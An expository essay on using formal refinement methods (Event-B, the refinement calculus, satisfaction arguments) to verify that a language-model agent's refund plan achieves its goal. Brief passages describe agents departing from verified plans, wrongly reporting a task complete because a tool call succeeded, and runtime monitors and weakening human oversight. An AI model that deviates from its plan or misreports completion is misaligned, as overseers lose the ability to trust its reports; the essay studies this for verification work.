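# Can formal refinement methods verify that an agent's plans achieve its stated goals?

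## What must be proved before a plan can be said to achieve a goal

Refinement is a family of proof methods from software engineering. An engineer starts with an abstract description of what a program must do, adds detail in steps, and proves at each step that the more detailed version behaves only in ways the abstract one allows. Goal decomposition is a related, higher-level technique for showing that achieving a set of subgoals together achieves a larger goal. Both matter for agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, because an agent's plan is also a procedure, and it would be useful to know before it runs whether it will produce the requested outcome. A small example can show what such a proof would have to contain.

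### A refund of 120 euros

An airline owes a customer 120 euros for a cancelled booking and assigns the case to an agent built on a language model. The agent can call three programs, known as tools: one looks up a booking, one pays out money and one sends the customer a confirmation.

The *goal* is a statement of the outcome wanted in the world, in this case that the customer has the 120 euros back. The *plan* is the procedure by which the agent means to achieve it. The agent looks up the booking. If the record shows a refund due and not yet paid, it orders a payment of that sum to the account on record. Once the payment tool returns a confirmation ID, the agent writes to the customer, and if anything else happens it passes the case to a member of staff. A *specification* states in a formal language, precisely enough for a proof, what such a procedure must do. One clause might require every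 payment to follow a lookup of the same booking and match the sum in that record.

Each tool also has a *contract*, which consists of a precondition that the caller must meet and a postcondition that the tool then guarantees. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that verifies agents' plans before running them, and uses a payment tool as its example of a contract. The precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid. The postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation ID.

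The goal is about the customer's bank account, but the plan consists entirely of tool calls, so reasoning about tool calls alone cannot prove that the plan achieves the goal. To connect the two, a proof also needs *domain assumptions*, which are statements about the world outside the agent that the proof takes as given.

### The satisfaction argument

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system is for, have known about this gap for decades. Jackson explains it with the example of a lift in *The meaning of requirements* (1997). The customer wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button. The computer can only switch a motor on and off and read some sensors, so it succeeds only because of facts about the building, such as that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting and travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Jackson writes this as E, S ⊢ R, where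 ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left by logic alone. If the environment has the properties E and the machine meets its specification S, then the requirement R holds in the world.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this into a general framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", also from 1997. According to Zave, the paper showed that requirements are only about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from that paper, puts domain assumptions in the indicative mood, since they describe the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. It puts requirements and specifications in the optative mood, which expresses wishes.

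Axel van Lamsweerde, who helped develop a goal-based method called KAOS, divides the premises more finely. The satisfaction argument, as van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, writes it, is

R, E, D ⊢ G

The letters here have different meanings from Jackson's. G is the goal. R stands for the requirements on the software agent, close to what Jackson calls the specification. E stands for expectations, which are demands on people, devices or other programs that the agent cannot enforce. D stands for domain properties, which describe the environment without demanding anything. In this notation, the refund example is as follows.

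| Letter | Statement | Who has to make it true |
|---|---|---|
| G | The customer has the 120 euros back | Everyone below, jointly |
| R | When the record shows a refund due, the agent orders one payment of the recorded sum to the recorded account | The agent |
| E1 | The record shows the sum the airline really owes | Airline staff |
| E2 | The payment provider transfers the money for every valid order | The provider |
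| E3 | The customer's bank credits what it receives | The bank |
| D1 | The account on record is open and belongs to this customer | Nobody; it is so or it is not |
| D2 | Money credited to an account is at its owner's disposal | Nobody |

By R, the agent orders a payment of the sum on record. By E1 that sum is 120 euros, by E2 the money reaches the bank, and by E3 it goes into the account. By D1 the account is the customer's, so by D2 the customer has the money. If any of these premises is removed, the conclusion no longer follows. Without D1, for example, every other premise can be true while the 120 euros are in a stranger's account. The plan's last branch, which refers problems to staff, needs its own expectation that the staff then pay.

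An airline can negotiate an expectation (E), for example by signing a service agreement with the provider, but it can only check whether a description (D) is true. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* divides descriptions into properties that hold by natural law and hypotheses that usually hold but may not. A lift engineer can rely on a fair amount of physics, but most of what a software agent relies on will be hypotheses. D1 in the refund case is one, since customers close accounts. The essay also requires the premises to be consistent with one another. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so an engineer could prove the goal from them even if the plan were wrong.

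Under van Lamsweerde's test, an agent can realise a goal alone only if it can monitor the quantities the goal refers to and control the ones the goal constrains. The refund agent cannot take responsibility for G alone, because it controls payment orders rather than balances and none of its three tools shows a balance. R is the most that anyone can assign to it. "The plan achieves the goal" is therefore always shorthand for a claim about the plan together with a provider, a bank and some facts.

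### Verification and validation

Calling a plan "correct" can mean that it meets its specification, which is what verification checks, or that the specification is the right one, which is what validation checks. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each into two checks. Verifying a system means showing that the program satisfies its specification, and that the specification satisfies the stated requirements if the stated domain properties hold. The satisfaction argument belongs to the second check, so it is part of verification. Validating a system means checking whether we have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant domain properties. Easterbrook regards verification as objective and, at least in principle, automatable, provided everything is written down precisely enough. Validation is always a matter of judgement because it involves comparing a text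 with the world.

Easterbrook borrows an example from Jackson in which an aircraft's reverse thrust must work only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification ties reverse thrust to pulses from sensors on the wheels. The argument that this meets the requirement is logically valid, but it relies on two domain properties: the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. In September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, the flight computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway and two people died. Several factors contributed, as Easterbrook notes, but one was that the second domain property is false on a wet runway, which no verification of the software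 against its specification could have caught.

The same kind of mistake can occur with a refund agent, though the stakes are lower. Verification can show that the plan always pays the recorded sum to the recorded account, but validation must determine whether it should still do so after the customer reports that account closed. In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and policy specifications, and people then check the airline's or shop's policy clause by clause to confirm that each enforceable rule has a counterpart in the specifications. This review is the validation, and any errors it misses carry over into the proofs. Premises can also become outdated. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the Zave and Jackson scheme to machine-learning systems, traces many failures to domain assumptions that engineers left vague, that did not hold in practice, or that changed over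 time.

### Safety and liveness, and three ways to check them

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never pays the same refund twice, never pays more than the record shows, and never confirms a payment it has not made. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the money arriving. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of these safety properties, but the customer is still owed 120 euros. A goal like the refund therefore always includes a liveness property, and a proof that covers only safety does not show that the plan achieves the goal.

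Jackson holds that a specification must reduce to two kinds of statement. The first forbids an event whenever some condition holds, and the second requires causing an event within time t whenever some condition holds. The deadline makes it possible to show that the second kind has been violated. A customer can hold the airline to paying "within five working days", but no finite record can show that it broke a promise to pay "eventually", because the payment could still come later.

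The plan verifier in Soteria checks that each tool call meets its precondition, that the plan complies with policy on every path, and that the plan cannot get stuck. The last property is related to liveness but weaker. A plan that ends by refusing the request satisfies it, which is correct when policy forbids the request, but this means the check does not prove that the customer gets the money. He and colleagues therefore define success by two criteria, conformance to the specifications and an environment that reflects the intended outcome.

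An engineer can check a property by testing, model checking or proof. Suppose the payment tool times out. The agent does not know whether the order went through, and if it tries again the customer may receive 240 euros. The engineer can *test* the plan by making a dummy payment tool time out once, then twice, and observing the result. Tests cover the cases somebody thought of, and for complex software, as Easterbrook observes, there may be too many combinations to try. *Model checking* is an automatic search through all the states of a model. Here it would try every order in which timeouts, retries and late replies can occur, and would output a sequence that leads to a double payment if there is one. The model usually has to be small enough to search, so it might allow at most five retries. A *proof* covers any number of retries and any sum, because it works on formulas instead of cases.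 A plan's *proof obligations* are the formulas that must hold for it to count as correct, and a *theorem prover* is a program that finds their proofs or checks every step of them. Soteria passes its obligations to an automated verifier called Dafny.

Of the three, proof covers the most cases. Testing still has the advantage that an engineer can run a test against the real payment provider, while a model checker or prover works on a description of it.

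### Why the question has become practical

A clerk can check a single refund by looking at the screen, without a formal proof. But agents built on language models now carry out long tasks whose steps people seldom read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the AI company Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an unusually heavy user of its own product, so other workplaces are probably some way behind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single step, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most single steps are harmless,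 so the 97% does not by itself prove inattention, but the contrast suggests that people use their judgement more on plans than on steps, which makes plans a sensible thing to check formally as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs.

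### From intent to outcome

Engineers usually need a chain of satisfaction arguments, in which the conclusion of one serves as a premise of the next. For an agent, the full chain has four links.

**Intent to specification.** When somebody at the airline wants the customer "refunded", a person or a system must translate that into formulas. It may be unclear whether a voucher counts, or a transfer that arrives three euros short because of a bank fee. Jackson gives "payment" as an example of a word that means different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times. His remedy is to write down, for each basic term, an informal rule for recognising what it refers to in the world. Such rules can be good enough for the purpose, but never perfect. Language-model agents add a further difficulty, which is central to *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026). The request often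 arrives incomplete ("prepare for a business trip"), so part of the specification must be created at run time, shortly before the agent acts on it.

**Specification to plan.** Refinement methods are designed to prove that a plan meets its specification. The specification and the plan are both formal texts, so a machine can check the whole link between them. The refund plan is simple enough to prove correct in this way.

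A conventional program runs more or less as written, but a language model may depart from a verified plan even when it has the plan in front of it. He and colleagues expect this, and by default their system shows the model the plan as guidance without forcing the model to follow it. A *runtime monitor*, which checks each action against the specification during execution, then blocks any call that would break a rule. The monitor directly secures safety but not liveness, because it can stop a second payment but cannot make the agent order the first one.

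**Execution to world.** A confirmation ID from the payment tool does not prove that the customer has received the money. Park lists, among the characteristic errors of agents, concluding that a task is complete because a call succeeded, without confirming that anything changed. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators faced a similar problem when a control panel indicated that a valve was shut although it was open. Jackson recounts that the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. The airline could give its agent a fourth tool that reads the provider's ledger, and have it wait for the entry before writing to the customer. The proof would then have to assume that a ledger entry means the money has moved, which is safer than assuming that the provider transfers money for every valid order.

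## How refinement proofs connect a procedure to its specification

In the 1960s, people who wanted to prove a program correct usually wrote the program first and then looked for a proof. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued for the reverse order in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968). In his example, one process puts items into a buffer, another takes them out, and nothing may be taken from an empty buffer. Dijkstra writes n for the number of items, so the requirement becomes n ≥ 0, and then checks which actions could break it. Adding an item is always safe, because n ≥ 0 implies n + 1 ≥ 0. Removing an item breaks the requirement unless n ≥ 1 beforehand, so the program must wait until then to remove one. The programmer finds the condition n ≥ 1 by attempting the proof, and then writes it into the program.

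### Stepwise refinement and the refinement calculus

Back (1980), in *On the Notion of Correct Refinement of Programs*, credits Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth with the technique of stepwise refinement and works out what makes a single step correct. One of Back's examples is a program that computes x to the power y. Its variables u, v and z satisfy the equation uᵛ · z = xʸ before and after every round of its loop. In the first version, the body of the loop is an instruction in English to decrease v while keeping the equation true. Any code that does this can replace the instruction. The programmer could subtract 1 from v and multiply z by u, which takes 1,000 rounds when y is 1,000. Or the program could halve v and square u whenever v is even, and do the subtraction and multiplication only when v is odd, which takes 15 rounds. Both versions stop when v is 0, and then z is the answer.

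By Back's definition, a program P′ refines a program P if P′ satisfies every specification that P satisfies. The guarantee this gives depends on which specifications are counted. If they require only that any answer the program gives is right (partial correctness), a program that runs forever can refine one that finishes. Total correctness rules this out by also requiring the program to give an answer.

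Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, put specifications and code into one language. Their specification statement w : [pre, post] means that, from a state where *pre* holds, the program changes only the variables w and ends in a state where *post* holds. If *credit* stands for the euros the customer has received, the refund is

credit : [credit = 0, credit = 120]

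This pairs a precondition with a postcondition, as a tool's contract does. The programmer replaces such statements with code, one at a time, until only code is left.

A replacement may work from more starting states than the original and allow fewer possible results. Morgan's example is a program that may halve x if x is even and may divide it by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. From 6 it can return 3 or 2, and from 7 it guarantees nothing. A second program halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, rounding down. It always returns 3 from 6 and 2 from 7. The second program refines the first because it does everything the first guarantees. This freedom to remove choices makes refinement useful, but it also causes the confidentiality problem described below.

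### Machines, events and proof obligations

An agent alternates between acting and waiting for replies, and other parties act in the meantime. Event-B, Jean-Raymond Abrial's successor to the B method, suits this better than a notation for programs that compute one answer. *An Introduction to the Event-B Modelling Method* (Hoang, 2013) describes its basic unit, the *machine*. A machine has variables v, whose values make up its state, and an *invariant* I(v), a formula that must hold in every state the machine can reach. It also has *events*, each with a *guard* G(v), the condition under which the event can occur, and an action Q(v, v′), which relates the values before the event to the values v′ after it. Constants and their axioms go in a separate *context*, which is a natural place for domain assumptions.

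To prove the invariant, the engineer shows that it holds at the start and that every event preserves it:

I(v), G(v), Q(v, v′) ⊢ I(v′)

By induction the invariant then holds however long the machine runs.

A refinement adds a more detailed machine with its own variables w. A *gluing invariant* J(v, w) defines which detailed states correspond to which abstract ones. In Hoang's example, a course management system, the abstract machine keeps a set of open courses and a separate record of who attends what. The detailed machine keeps a single table listing the participants of each open course. The gluing invariant requires that the open courses are exactly those with an entry in the table, and that both machines record the same participants for each course.

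Suppose a detailed event with guard H and action R refines an abstract event with guard G and action Q. Leaving out event parameters, the engineer has two things to prove:

Guard strengthening: I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ G(v)

Simulation: I(v), J(v, w), H(w), R(w, w′) ⊢ ∃v′ · Q(v, v′) ∧ J(v′, w′)

Guard strengthening means that the detailed event can occur only when the abstract one could. Simulation means that when the detailed event occurs, the abstract event can change the abstract state so that the two states correspond again. A detailed event with no abstract counterpart must refine *skip*, an event that can always occur and changes nothing.

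### The refund, proved

The abstract machine for the refund has one variable, *credit*, which starts at 0. Its invariant is that credit is either 0 or 120, and it has one event:

Refund: when credit = 0, then credit := 120

The event preserves the invariant, and its guard is false once the event has occurred, so the machine can never credit the customer twice. Showing that the event occurs at all requires further proof obligations, because this is a liveness property.

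The detailed machine follows the agent's plan. Its variable *stage* records how far the agent has got, *sum* holds the amount the agent has read, and *sent* is the total the provider has transferred for this booking. At the start, *stage* = start, and *sum* and *sent* are both 0. The context contains the axiom record = 120, which expresses the expectation that the airline's record is right.

| Event | Guard | Action | Refines |
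|---|---|---|---|
| LookUp | stage = start | sum := record; stage := found | skip |
| Pay | stage = found | sent := sent + sum; stage := paid | Refund |
| Confirm | stage = paid | stage := told | skip |

The gluing invariant has four clauses:

- J1: credit = sent.
- J2: if stage is start or found, then sent = 0.
- J3: if stage is found, then sum = 120.
- J4: if stage is paid or told, then sent = 120.

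J1 connects the two machines, and the other clauses describe only the detailed one. J4 includes a safety requirement from the original case, that the agent never confirms a payment it has not made. J1 also equates the money the provider has transferred with the money the customer has. This equality is true by stipulation in the model, but in the world it depends on the other premises of the satisfaction argument.

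*Pay* has to refine *Refund*. For guard strengthening, the engineer must derive credit = 0. *Pay*'s guard gives stage = found, so sent = 0 by J2, and therefore credit = 0 by J1. For simulation, *Refund* sets credit to 120, so J1 still holds only if sent also becomes 120. It does, because *Pay* adds sum to sent, which gives 0 + 120 by J2 and J3. J4 then holds too, and J2 and J3 no longer apply because the stage is now paid.

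*LookUp* refines skip. It changes neither credit nor sent, so J1 and J2 still hold. J3 holds because sum takes the value of record, which is 120 by the axiom. Without the axiom, the proof would stop here, because record might be 210. *Confirm* also changes neither amount, and J4 carries over from paid to told. At the start, credit and sent are both 0, which completes the proof.

### A retry that can pay 240 euros

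Two new events describe a timeout of the payment tool, after which the agent tries again. Both occur when the stage is *found*. In *OrderLost*, the order never reaches the provider and nothing changes, so the event refines *skip*. In *ReplyLost*, the provider carries out the order and adds *sum* to *sent*, but the reply never reaches the agent, so the stage remains *found*.

*ReplyLost* moves money, so it has to refine *Refund*. The proof fails because the stage is still "found" after the event, and J2 requires sent = 0 at that stage, but sent is 120.

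A failed obligation does not always mean a faulty plan, since the engineer may have chosen the wrong invariant. Suppose the engineer weakens J2 so that it covers only the start stage. Guard strengthening then fails for *Pay*, because credit = 0 no longer follows from stage = found. The real problem is that the agent is about to pay a customer who may already have the money. If *LookUp*, *ReplyLost* and *Pay* occur in that order, sent goes from 0 to 120 to 240. By J1, credit would also be 240, a value the abstract machine never reaches, so the proof would fail however the engineer changed the other clauses.

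Suppose the engineer changes J1 so that credit is 120 whenever sent is at least 120, and 0 otherwise. The engineer also splits each payment event in two, so that a first payment refines *Refund* and a repeated payment refines skip. With suitable supporting clauses, every obligation is now provable, but the plan still pays out 240 euros. The proof is logically valid, but "credit" no longer means the amount the customer received. A theorem prover cannot detect this, so somebody has to review the gluing invariant as carefully as the specification.

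The honest repair is to change the plan. Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller attaches to an order. The provider carries out the first order with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result, without moving money again. The agent derives one key from the booking number and sends it with every attempt. A new variable *used*, initially false, records whether the provider has carried out an order with that key. *LookUp*, *OrderLost* and *Confirm* stay as they were, and two events replace *Pay* and *ReplyLost*:

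| Event | Guard | Action | Refines |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstOrder | stage = found and used = false | sent := sent + sum; used := true; stage becomes found or paid | Refund |
| RepeatOrder | stage = found and used = true | stage becomes found or paid | skip |

The stage becomes paid if the reply arrives and stays found if it does not. The engineer keeps J1 and J3 and replaces J2 and J4 with three conditions: sent is 0 while used is false, sent is 120 once used is true, and used is true whenever the stage is paid or told.

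The proof now succeeds, and it covers any number of retries. When *FirstOrder* occurs, used is false, so sent and credit are both 0, and afterwards both are 120. *RepeatOrder* changes neither amount, and if it moves the stage to paid, its guard ensures that used is true.

The repair adds the assumption that the provider checks the key and transfers the money in one indivisible step, and remembers the key for as long as the agent might retry. The agent must also reuse the same key when it retries. If a language model makes up a new key for each attempt, the provider could still transfer 240 euros.

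### What later steps inherit

Refinement is transitive, meaning that if a second program satisfies every specification the first does, and a third satisfies every specification the second does, the third also satisfies every specification the first does. An engineer can therefore extend the refund machine to many bookings, and later turn it into code, by checking each version only against the one before it. In Hoang's course example, the last machine adds no new requirements and inherits all the earlier ones.

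Morgan and colleagues also prove that refining one fragment of a program refines the whole, as long as the fragments are joined by sequencing, conditionals and loops. The airline could therefore change its payment provider without proving the plan again, provided the new tool meets the old contract. The theorem does not cover two agents working on the same refund in parallel, because these constructions run one fragment at a time. In Event-B, an engineer would put both agents' events into one machine and prove the invariant for all of them. The customer can receive 240 euros if each agent has its own key, but if both derive the key from the booking number, the second agent's order counts as a repeat.

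Safety properties proved early hold in all later models because every run of the detailed machine has a matching run of the abstract one. Hoang and Abrial (2011), in *Reasoning about Liveness Properties in Event-B*, call this advantage crucial for building systems that are correct by construction. Since credit never reaches 240 in the abstract machine, and J1 equates credit with sent, sent never reaches 240 either. The meaning of the inherited property depends on the gluing invariant that translates it.

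### Whether a correct plan always has a proof

If the obligations hold, the plan meets its specification. The converse is less obvious, because a correct plan might have no proof of this kind. In 1988 Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied the question for *refinement mappings*, which are functions that assign an abstract state to each detailed state. A mapping has to satisfy four conditions:

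- It leaves everything visible from outside unchanged.
- It takes initial states to initial states.
- It takes every detailed step to an abstract step or to no change.
- It takes complete runs to runs that meet the abstract liveness requirements.

If the money sent counts as visible, the first condition rules out the trick with J1, which presented 240 euros as 120.

Sometimes no such function exists even though the plan is correct. The abstract specification may record something the plan doesn't need to store, take more internal steps than the plan, or make a choice earlier. Suppose the specification fixes at the outset whether the customer gets a transfer or a voucher, while in the plan this is decided only after the customer replies. Their visible behavior is the same, but the plan's early state doesn't determine the choice.

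Abadi and Lamport handle these cases by adding variables that do not affect visible behaviour. A *history variable* records what has happened, and a *prophecy variable* guesses what will happen and can also add internal steps. They prove that, with such variables added to the detailed specification, a mapping always exists if the detailed version really does implement the abstract one and three conditions hold. As Abadi and Lamport state them, one condition concerns the detailed specification and two the abstract one:

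- The detailed specification is *machine closed*, meaning that its liveness requirements do not introduce any extra safety requirements.
- The abstract specification has *finite invisible nondeterminism*, meaning that any finite stretch of visible behaviour is compatible with only finitely many choices of hidden state.
- The abstract specification is *internally continuous*, meaning that one can recognise a forbidden run from its visible part together with a finite portion of the complete run.

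A counter shows why the second condition matters. One specification lets the counter go up from 0 and requires it to stop eventually. In another, a hidden number is chosen at the start and the counter runs until it reaches that number. Both specifications allow the same visible behaviour, but infinitely many hidden numbers are compatible with the initial 0, and a prophecy variable of the 1988 kind can range over only finitely many values. The refund example is much easier because its abstract machine has no hidden variables and neither machine has a liveness requirement.

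Three decades later, Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, admitted that they had never managed to define the original prophecy variables for a realistic example. They offer an easier-to-use version and adapt a proof by Wim Hesselink that a mapping exists without the three conditions, provided the language for writing proofs is expressive enough. However, the general construction puts an entire run of the system into a single constant. They say this defeats the purpose of refinement mappings, which is to let people reason about states instead of whole runs. A failed search for a proof therefore never shows by itself that an agent's plan violates its specification, as a run that pays 240 euros would.

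### What refinement does not preserve

A correct refinement step can break confidentiality. Suppose the abstract machine allows the confirmation ID to be any eight-digit number, regardless of the customer's account, so that seeing the ID reveals nothing about the account. A programmer then implements this choice by using the last eight digits of the account number. Simulation holds because the ID is still an eight-digit number, so the step is a valid refinement, but anyone who reads the confirmation now learns most of the account number.

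The reason is that safety properties can be checked one run at a time, whereas checking confidentiality requires comparing runs. For the ID to reveal nothing about the account, every run with one account must have a counterpart with another account and the same ID. Refinement may remove runs, and here it removed the counterparts. Back's definition allows for this, since refinement preserves only the properties that the chosen specifications can express. An engineer who cares about secrecy has to state it as a separate requirement and check it again at each level of detail.

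A system can satisfy a weak specification without doing anything useful. Like the refund agent that does nothing, the lift in Hoang and Abrial's example never moves, so it satisfies the requirement that its door be closed while it moves. A specification can also be weak because it leaves things out. A new event refines skip if it does not change the abstract variables, and the abstract refund machine has only one variable, credit. An event in which the agent pays a stranger 500 euros or deletes the customer's other bookings does not change credit, so it also refines skip. For an agent with many tools, the abstract machine therefore needs variables for everything the agent must not change.

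Morgan calls the statement [true, false] a *miracle* because its postcondition can never hold. It refines every program, but no executable code refines it, so a programmer who introduces one by mistake will be unable to finish the program. Event-B's feasibility obligation catches the same mistake by requiring every event that can occur to have at least one possible result.

A contradiction among the conditions for acting is more dangerous. No starting state satisfies the precondition of credit : [false, credit = 120], so the statement requires nothing of a program, and even a program that does nothing refines it. Adding the guard sum ≠ 120 to *Pay* in the original machine has a similar effect. By J3, this guard is never true when the stage is found. Guard strengthening, simulation and invariant preservation for *Pay* then hold trivially, because their premises are contradictory. Every safety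 obligation is proved, but the agent looks up the booking and stops without paying.

Hoang gives a further obligation, *relative deadlock-freeness*, that exposes this fault. It requires that whenever some abstract event can occur, some detailed event can too. The obligation fails here because credit is still 0 after the lookup, so the abstract event *Refund* could occur but no detailed event can. An agent that looked up the same booking over and over would still pass, because it would always have an event available.

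## Proving that the goal is eventually reached

A refund agent that stops after looking up the booking, or keeps looking it up forever, obeys every safety rule but never pays the customer. In 2011 Hoang and Abrial gave rules for proving that an Event-B model has neither failure. They cite a survey of more than 500 specifications in which 45% of the properties required something to happen, while only 27% could be expressed as invariants.

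### A variant and freedom from deadlock

Let P be the condition the plan should reach. The central rule proves □◇P, "always eventually P", which means that at every point of a run P either holds or will hold later. The engineer chooses a *variant* V, an expression with a whole-number value, and proves two formulas for every event, where G is the event's guard and Q its action:

¬P(v), G(v) ⊢ V(v) ∈ ℕ

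¬P(v), G(v), Q(v, v′) ⊢ V(v′) < V(v)

So as long as P is false, V is a natural number whenever an event can occur, and every event lowers it. A machine with this property is *convergent* while P is false. The engineer also proves *deadlock freedom*, which means that while P is false at least one event can occur:

¬P(v) ⊢ G₁(v) ∨ G₂(v) ∨ … ∨ Gₙ(v)

Together these are enough. If a run went on forever with P false from some point onwards, every later step would lower V, which is impossible because a natural number cannot decrease forever. If a run stops, it is in a state where no event can occur, and by deadlock freedom P is true in that state.

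"Always eventually P" allows P to become false again later, as when a bank returns a payment. Hoang and Abrial have a separate rule for "eventually always P", which essentially adds the condition that no event raises the variant while P is true.

### Three attempts to pay

The repaired refund plan can retry forever, so the airline sets a limit. A new variable *left* starts at 3 and counts the remaining attempts. When none remain, the agent passes the case to staff. The variant V is left + 2 at the start, left + 1 once the agent has found the booking, and 0 at every later stage.

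| Event | Guard | Action | Effect on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookUp | stage = start | as before | 5 to 4 |
| OrderLost | stage = found and left > 0 | left := left − 1 | falls by 1 |
| FirstOrder, RepeatOrder | as before, and left > 0 | as before, and left := left − 1 | falls by 1, or to 0 if the reply arrives |
| HandOver | stage = found and left = 0 | stage := staff | 1 to 0 |

Let P be "paid or handed to a person", which holds when the stage is paid, told or staff. While P is false, every event that can occur lowers V, and at least one event can always occur: *LookUp* at the start, an attempt while any are left, and *HandOver* after that. The rule therefore applies, and since V starts at 5, P becomes true within five steps.

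If P is "paid" alone, the variant still works, but deadlock freedom fails because at the stage *staff*, P is false and no event can occur. This failure is correct, because the agent has no way to pay the customer if the provider is down all afternoon.

To prove "paid", the engineer has to add an assumption, for example that one of any three attempts succeeds. In the model, this becomes a guard that lets an attempt fail only when *left* is greater than 1. Then *left* is at least 1 whenever the stage is found, so *HandOver* never occurs and the proof succeeds. But the guard restricts events that belong to the provider and the network. The model no longer contains any run with three failures, and if one happens in reality, the theorem does not apply to it. The airline should therefore keep the handover in the plan, even though it is dead code in the model. It could also add an event in which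 staff pay the customer, and rely on an expectation about its staff instead.

The customer may already have been paid when a case is handed over to a clerk. If the provider carried out an order but every reply was lost, *sent* is 120 at the handover, and a clerk who then pays by hand brings it to 240. The model has no event for the clerk, so none of the proofs about it rule out this double payment.

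### Fairness, and who has to provide it

If the airline drops the limit and lets the agent retry until a reply arrives, "paid" has no variant. *OrderLost* would have to decrease V, but it changes nothing.

Event-B assumes only that as long as some events can occur, one of them does, which Hudon and Hoang (2013) call minimal progress in *Systems Design Guided by Progress Concerns*. That event could be *OrderLost* every time. A *fairness assumption* excludes such runs. Under *weak fairness*, an event that can occur at every moment from some point onwards eventually does occur. *Strong fairness* also covers events that can occur again and again but with interruptions. If the provider is always up, weak fairness for successful payments is enough to prove that "paid" is eventually reached. If it shuts down every night, successful payments aren't possible at every moment, so the proof needs strong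 fairness.

The engineer must also assume fairness for the right events. *FirstOrder* and *RepeatOrder* can each leave the stage at found or move it to paid, so fairness towards them guarantees that the agent keeps ordering, but not that a reply ever arrives. The engineer has to make the cases in which a reply arrives separate events and assume fairness for those.

Who has to make the fairness assumption true depends on who controls the event. Ferrarotti, Rivière and colleagues (2024) note in *A Complete Fragment of LTL(EB)* that in Event-B the environment, not the machine, is commonly taken to make the open choices. On that reading, the provider and the network determine whether a reply arrives, and fairness of replies is one more expectation in the satisfaction argument. The agent controls whether it tries again. The program that runs the agent must keep giving it turns, and the agent must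 use them, which a language model does not do if it gives up after the second timeout.

Fairness is a convenient assumption, but it sets no deadline, so no finite number of failed attempts can refute it. The assumption that one of any three attempts succeeds is less likely to be true, but a third timeout would refute it, and an airline could write it into a service agreement.

### How a refinement step can lose progress

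Safety properties carry over to every later model, but liveness properties may not. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a model of a lift with two events, moving to the top floor and moving to the ground floor. (LTL is linear temporal logic, a notation for properties that use "always" and "eventually".) In this model, every trip up is eventually followed by a trip down. A refinement adds events for opening and closing the doors, and the lift can move only while they are closed. Both new events refine *skip*, so the step is valid. But the lift may now never come down, because the doors may open and close forever or the lift may stop for good with its doors open.

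An agent can just as easily stop making progress. If the engineer adds an event in which the agent checks the provider's ledger before each attempt, that event also refines *skip*, and an agent that checks forever violates no safety obligation.

Event-B has a partial remedy. The engineer can label a new event *convergent*, which means that it must lower a variant, or *anticipated*, which means that it must not raise the variant and that the proof of convergence can wait until a later model. Schneider and colleagues prove that a temporal property of one machine also holds for the last machine in the chain under three conditions:

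- No event in the last machine is still anticipated.
- The last machine is free of deadlock.
- The truth of the property depends only on events that the earlier machine already had.

Their vending machine example shows why the guarantee applies only to the final model. In the first model, after a customer selects something, the machine eventually dispenses something. The next model adds unlimited payment, so a customer can insert coins forever and the guarantee no longer holds. In the final model, a customer can pay only while the credit is below the stock, so payment converges and the guarantee holds again.

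The second condition suits systems that should never stop, such as lifts and vending machines, better than a refund plan, which has to finish. The engineer can avoid this problem by giving the abstract refund machine an event that changes nothing and can occur only when credit is 120. A finished plan can then repeat this event forever, while a plan that stops with the customer unpaid still counts as deadlocked. The third condition also proved awkward. *Foundations for using Linear Temporal Logic in Event-B refinement* (Hoang, Schneider and colleagues, 2016) removed it by translating the property at each refinement step. For instance, "the next event is a selection" becomes "after some number of new events, the next old one is a selection".

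### Building progress into the method

Unit-B, the method Hudon and Hoang propose, makes fairness part of each event. A guard determines when an event may occur, and two *schedules*, one coarse and one fine, determine when it must. If the coarse schedule stays true forever and the fine schedule becomes true again and again, the event has to occur, and a refinement may not weaken this guarantee.

Their example is a railway station that every train must eventually leave. In the first model, a train can depart from anywhere in the station, and its schedule requires it to. The second model allows departures only from the exit block, a stretch of track at the end of the station. The refinement rule then requires a proof that every train reaches the exit block and stays there until it departs. This cannot be proved until trains can move, so the engineer adds events that take them to a platform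 and then to the exit block. The third model adds the safety rule of one train per block. A train may then have to wait at its platform, so the engineer must prove that the exit block repeatedly becomes free, which it does because trains keep departing from it. The liveness requirement therefore leads the engineer to much of the design, and the safety rule cannot bring the station to a standstill unnoticed. However, the 2013 rules cover only refinements that keep all earlier variables, so they would not cover one that replaces *credit* with *sent*.

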